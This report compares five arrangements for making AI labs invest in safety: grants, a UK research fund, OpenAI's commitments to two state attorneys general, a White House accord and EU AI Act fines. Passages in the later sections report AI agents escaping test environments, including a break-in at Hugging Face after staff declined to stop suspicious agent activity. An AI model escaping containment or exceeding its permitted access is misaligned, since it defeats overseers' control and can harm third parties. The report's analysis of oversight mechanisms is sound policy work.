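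An arrangement that relies on one person's judgment also depends on that person's independence. Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Karnofsky later said in an interview that the board seat let the foundation help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up AI. Little of what he did on the board is public, so outsiders can't tell how much the $30 million improved safety.

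### Monthly pay for reported progress

The UK government's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, funds research in smaller amounts. Its grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies can apply, but companies have to accept extra terms.

Frontier labs are mostly funders in these agreements. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all back the fund, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of its £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round. Those projects would average only £450,000 each even if they received the whole £27 million, and the fund plans another round.

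The fund pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit a report based on their milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. A team that stops working and has nothing to report loses its next payment, so the fund never has to recover a large sum. But researchers have to cover the first month's costs themselves, which is hard for a group without savings.

Paying in arrears also prevents a team from diverting an advance. In the two-year research example, the temptation to do so raised the first-year reward. But that reward was for a solution, while the Alignment Project pays for progress. Under the guidance, a team that solves its problem in half the time gets no bonus and may lose the remaining months of funding.

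Much of the fund's checking relies on the researchers' own reports, supplemented by meetings with its staff. The fund reviews a final report to see whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes, but by then it has paid for most of the work. This is probably acceptable for exploratory research, where an honest team may find nothing. It would be riskier in a contract for safeguards that a lab must have working by a particular date.

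### Promises in return for permission

In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan in court, but they agreed not to object in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the commitments would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety.

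The signed text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main terms on safety are:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
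- The committee's chair can't sit on the corporation's board. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

These terms deal with unforeseen capabilities by having a committee judge each model when it is ready, so nobody had to define a dangerous capability in advance. This avoids the measurement problems of a capability trigger, but it works only if the committee is well informed and willing to act.

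There is some evidence that the committee is willing to use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that checked OpenAI's compliance clause by clause, welcomed this but noted that nobody has explained when or why the committee used its powers. The testimony weakens the objection of a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

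It is less clear whether the committee is well informed. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and couldn't establish whether anyone told it about the security failures that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by its agents to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it wasn't required.

That was the kind of decision the agreement was meant to govern, but a breach would be hard to prove. To show that directors had considered profits, California would need evidence of what they were thinking. It is much easier to check whether OpenAI meets the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, OpenAI hadn't named one, and the two directors it had recently added served on both boards. Its first annual report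 was also still to come.

Under its memorandum with OpenAI, California can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. The state can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review certain major changes. But the memorandum sets no fine for violations. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to appoint a director or publish a report, but that might take months.

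The attorneys general also gave up their strongest threat at the outset, because OpenAI got its restructuring immediately while most of its duties lay in the future. The Alignment Project, by contrast, pays only after the work is done. California's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having disclosed all the important facts, but a threat to undo the completed restructuring isn't very credible because doing so would be very disruptive.

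In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the same advocates still judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, which would have removed the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether.

### An accord without penalties

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring and an outside auditor assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers.

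The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and outsiders would struggle to compare audits across companies.

The accord mentions that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If labs believed that poor compliance would lead to stricter rules, that prospect could work like a fine. But Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, so the threat is weak for now.

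On 3 December, the companies agreed to a timetable for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time, because it has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

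These dates make it easier to see which companies have done nothing, but they don't improve the work, because each company could hire its auditor on time and still set itself a low standard.

### Fines under European law

The EU can impose its rules without the labs' consent. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Of the five arrangements, only this one bases a lab's legal duties partly on its model's capabilities.

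A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives labs a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Developers may also comply in other ways, as Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict access to them. A company with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

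Suppose a lab with €20 billion in turnover can save €200 million by skipping tests. Its maximum fine is €600 million, so the fine deters it only if the lab thinks the chance of paying it in full is more than one in three.

Delay weakens the fine further. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Steps in an investigation could restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. If the lab discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a fine that arrives after ten years counts for less than 40 percent of its amount. The lab would then run the tests only if it thought the full fine was at least 86 percent likely.

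Losing the European market would cost this lab more. If a fifth of its sales were in Europe, a one-year ban would reduce its revenue by €4 billion. But the Commission might hesitate to ban a lab that Europe had come to depend on.

In late August 2026, the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, while developers of advanced models had to describe their security, outside testing and monitoring. Companies can be fined for false or misleading answers.

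On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were a possible next step (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A regulator that learns of incidents from the press will probably miss some, which makes a fine less likely.

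*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. Some argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official said that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If that reading holds, a lab could leave much of the required work until shortly before release. A possible fine for an escape would give the lab some reason to start sooner, but only to the extent that it expected an escape.

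Making promises legally enforceable can also lead a lab to promise less. Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of OpenAI's older voluntary policy. The older policy calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical capability in certain fields, and it covers models used inside the company. According to the campaign, the new framework omits the commitment to stop and mostly covers models released to outsiders. A law that enforces promises labs write themselves should also set a minimum for what those promises contain.

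### The five side by side

| Arrangement | What it rewards or punishes | Does it depend on capability? | Does it reward early work? | Who checks | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Gives general support, with a board seat for the funder | No | No | The funder, through its director and reviews | The funder may not renew |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Pays for reported progress on research | No | No bonus for finishing early | The fund's staff, mainly from reports | The fund can withhold the next payment |
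| OpenAI's commitments to two states, 2025 | The states drop their objections in return for duties on governance | Only through the safety committee's judgment | No, but some duties have dates | The committee and the attorneys general | California can go to court, but no fixed fine |
| White House accord, 2026 | No payment or penalty | It covers frontier models, with no set threshold | No, but it now has dates | Each company's own auditor and board committee | Bad publicity, perhaps new laws |
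| EU rules, enforceable since 2026 | Fines for inadequate safeguards or false answers | Yes, the most advanced models carry extra duties | No, and duties during testing are in dispute | The Commission and outside evaluators | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or restricted access |

### Which devices are in use?

Most devices used in practice are simple, such as payment in arrears, fixed dates, compulsory reports and fines. The agreements that try to cover unknown future capabilities give someone the power to decide later. For example, Open Philanthropy got a vote on OpenAI's board, and the attorneys general preserved a committee that can stop a release. Much of the theory in earlier sections assumes instead that both sides can list the possible outcomes and set a payment for each.

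California can require the nonprofit to pay for experts, which makes inspections cheaper for the state. However, this right covers only certain corporate changes, not routine safety testing.

None of the five agreements is known to pay extra for work done before anyone knows whether it will be needed. None offers a prize that shrinks on a published schedule, requires a bond that a lab forfeits for missing a deadline, or delays a lab's pay until the lab has gone years without an accident. The accord took effect without a clause releasing a company if its rivals broke their commitments, but companies don't need one because they can leave at any time.

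The EU lets labs follow the code or comply another way. The Commission can learn little from a lab's choice about how expensive safety is for that lab. The choice is a little like the menus that get labs to reveal their costs, but labs have the same legal duties either way, and neither option carries a payment designed to attract a particular kind of lab.

### Why are the others missing?

Ignorance is probably only a small part of the explanation. The basic theory is decades old, and governments and foundations have already run a complicated payment scheme, the vaccine commitment. The Alignment Project even funds a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann, whose models of research funding were discussed earlier, and Stephen Morris, though their project is about rules for AI systems in use, not contracts with the labs that build them. But most models that apply this theory to AI labs date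 from 2025 or 2026, too late for the drafters of the earlier agreements to use.

Caution is a better explanation for the grants. Open Philanthropy said it chose influence over specific research partly because it couldn't plan far ahead. The Alignment Project uses a standard government funding agreement that applicants can't negotiate, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Simple terms make sense for small grants. If lawyers and an arbiter cost £50,000 per project, they would use up at least a ninth of the average grant. In a £100 million contract with a frontier lab, £50,000 would be trivial, so cost alone can't justify simple terms.

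Microsoft and OpenAI replaced a capability trigger with fixed dates, which suggests that complicated terms are risky even for rich parties. This counts against payments that depend on measuring AGI, but not against a deposit that a lab forfeits if it fails to give inspectors access by 1 March.

The principal's bargaining position seems to matter more. In 2017 OpenAI was looking for donors, and a foundation offering $10 million a year got a seat on its board. Today OpenAI is itself a donor to the Alignment Project and gives it more than five times the project's usual maximum grant, so a £1 million grant is unlikely to change OpenAI's plans. California and Delaware secured an agreement that includes the power to halt releases because OpenAI needed their cooperation.

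Weak bargaining power doesn't fully explain why these agreements lack bonds and early-work payments, since the strongest principals didn't ask for them either. The attorneys general had authority over OpenAI through charity law, which is probably why they negotiated over who controls the charity and its business instead. The EU has to write general rules for many companies, which leaves less room for a payment schedule fitted to one lab. The White House could have pressed for much more but chose a voluntary approach. Five public cases are too few to settle why these terms are missing, and confidential contracts may include them.

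A state has the most leverage when a lab needs its permission, and that may happen again soon. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the plan would weaken the nonprofit's right to appoint the corporation's directors, OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents. That is very little time to design a bond or a schedule of payments, so the state would need to prepare its terms before the notice arrived.
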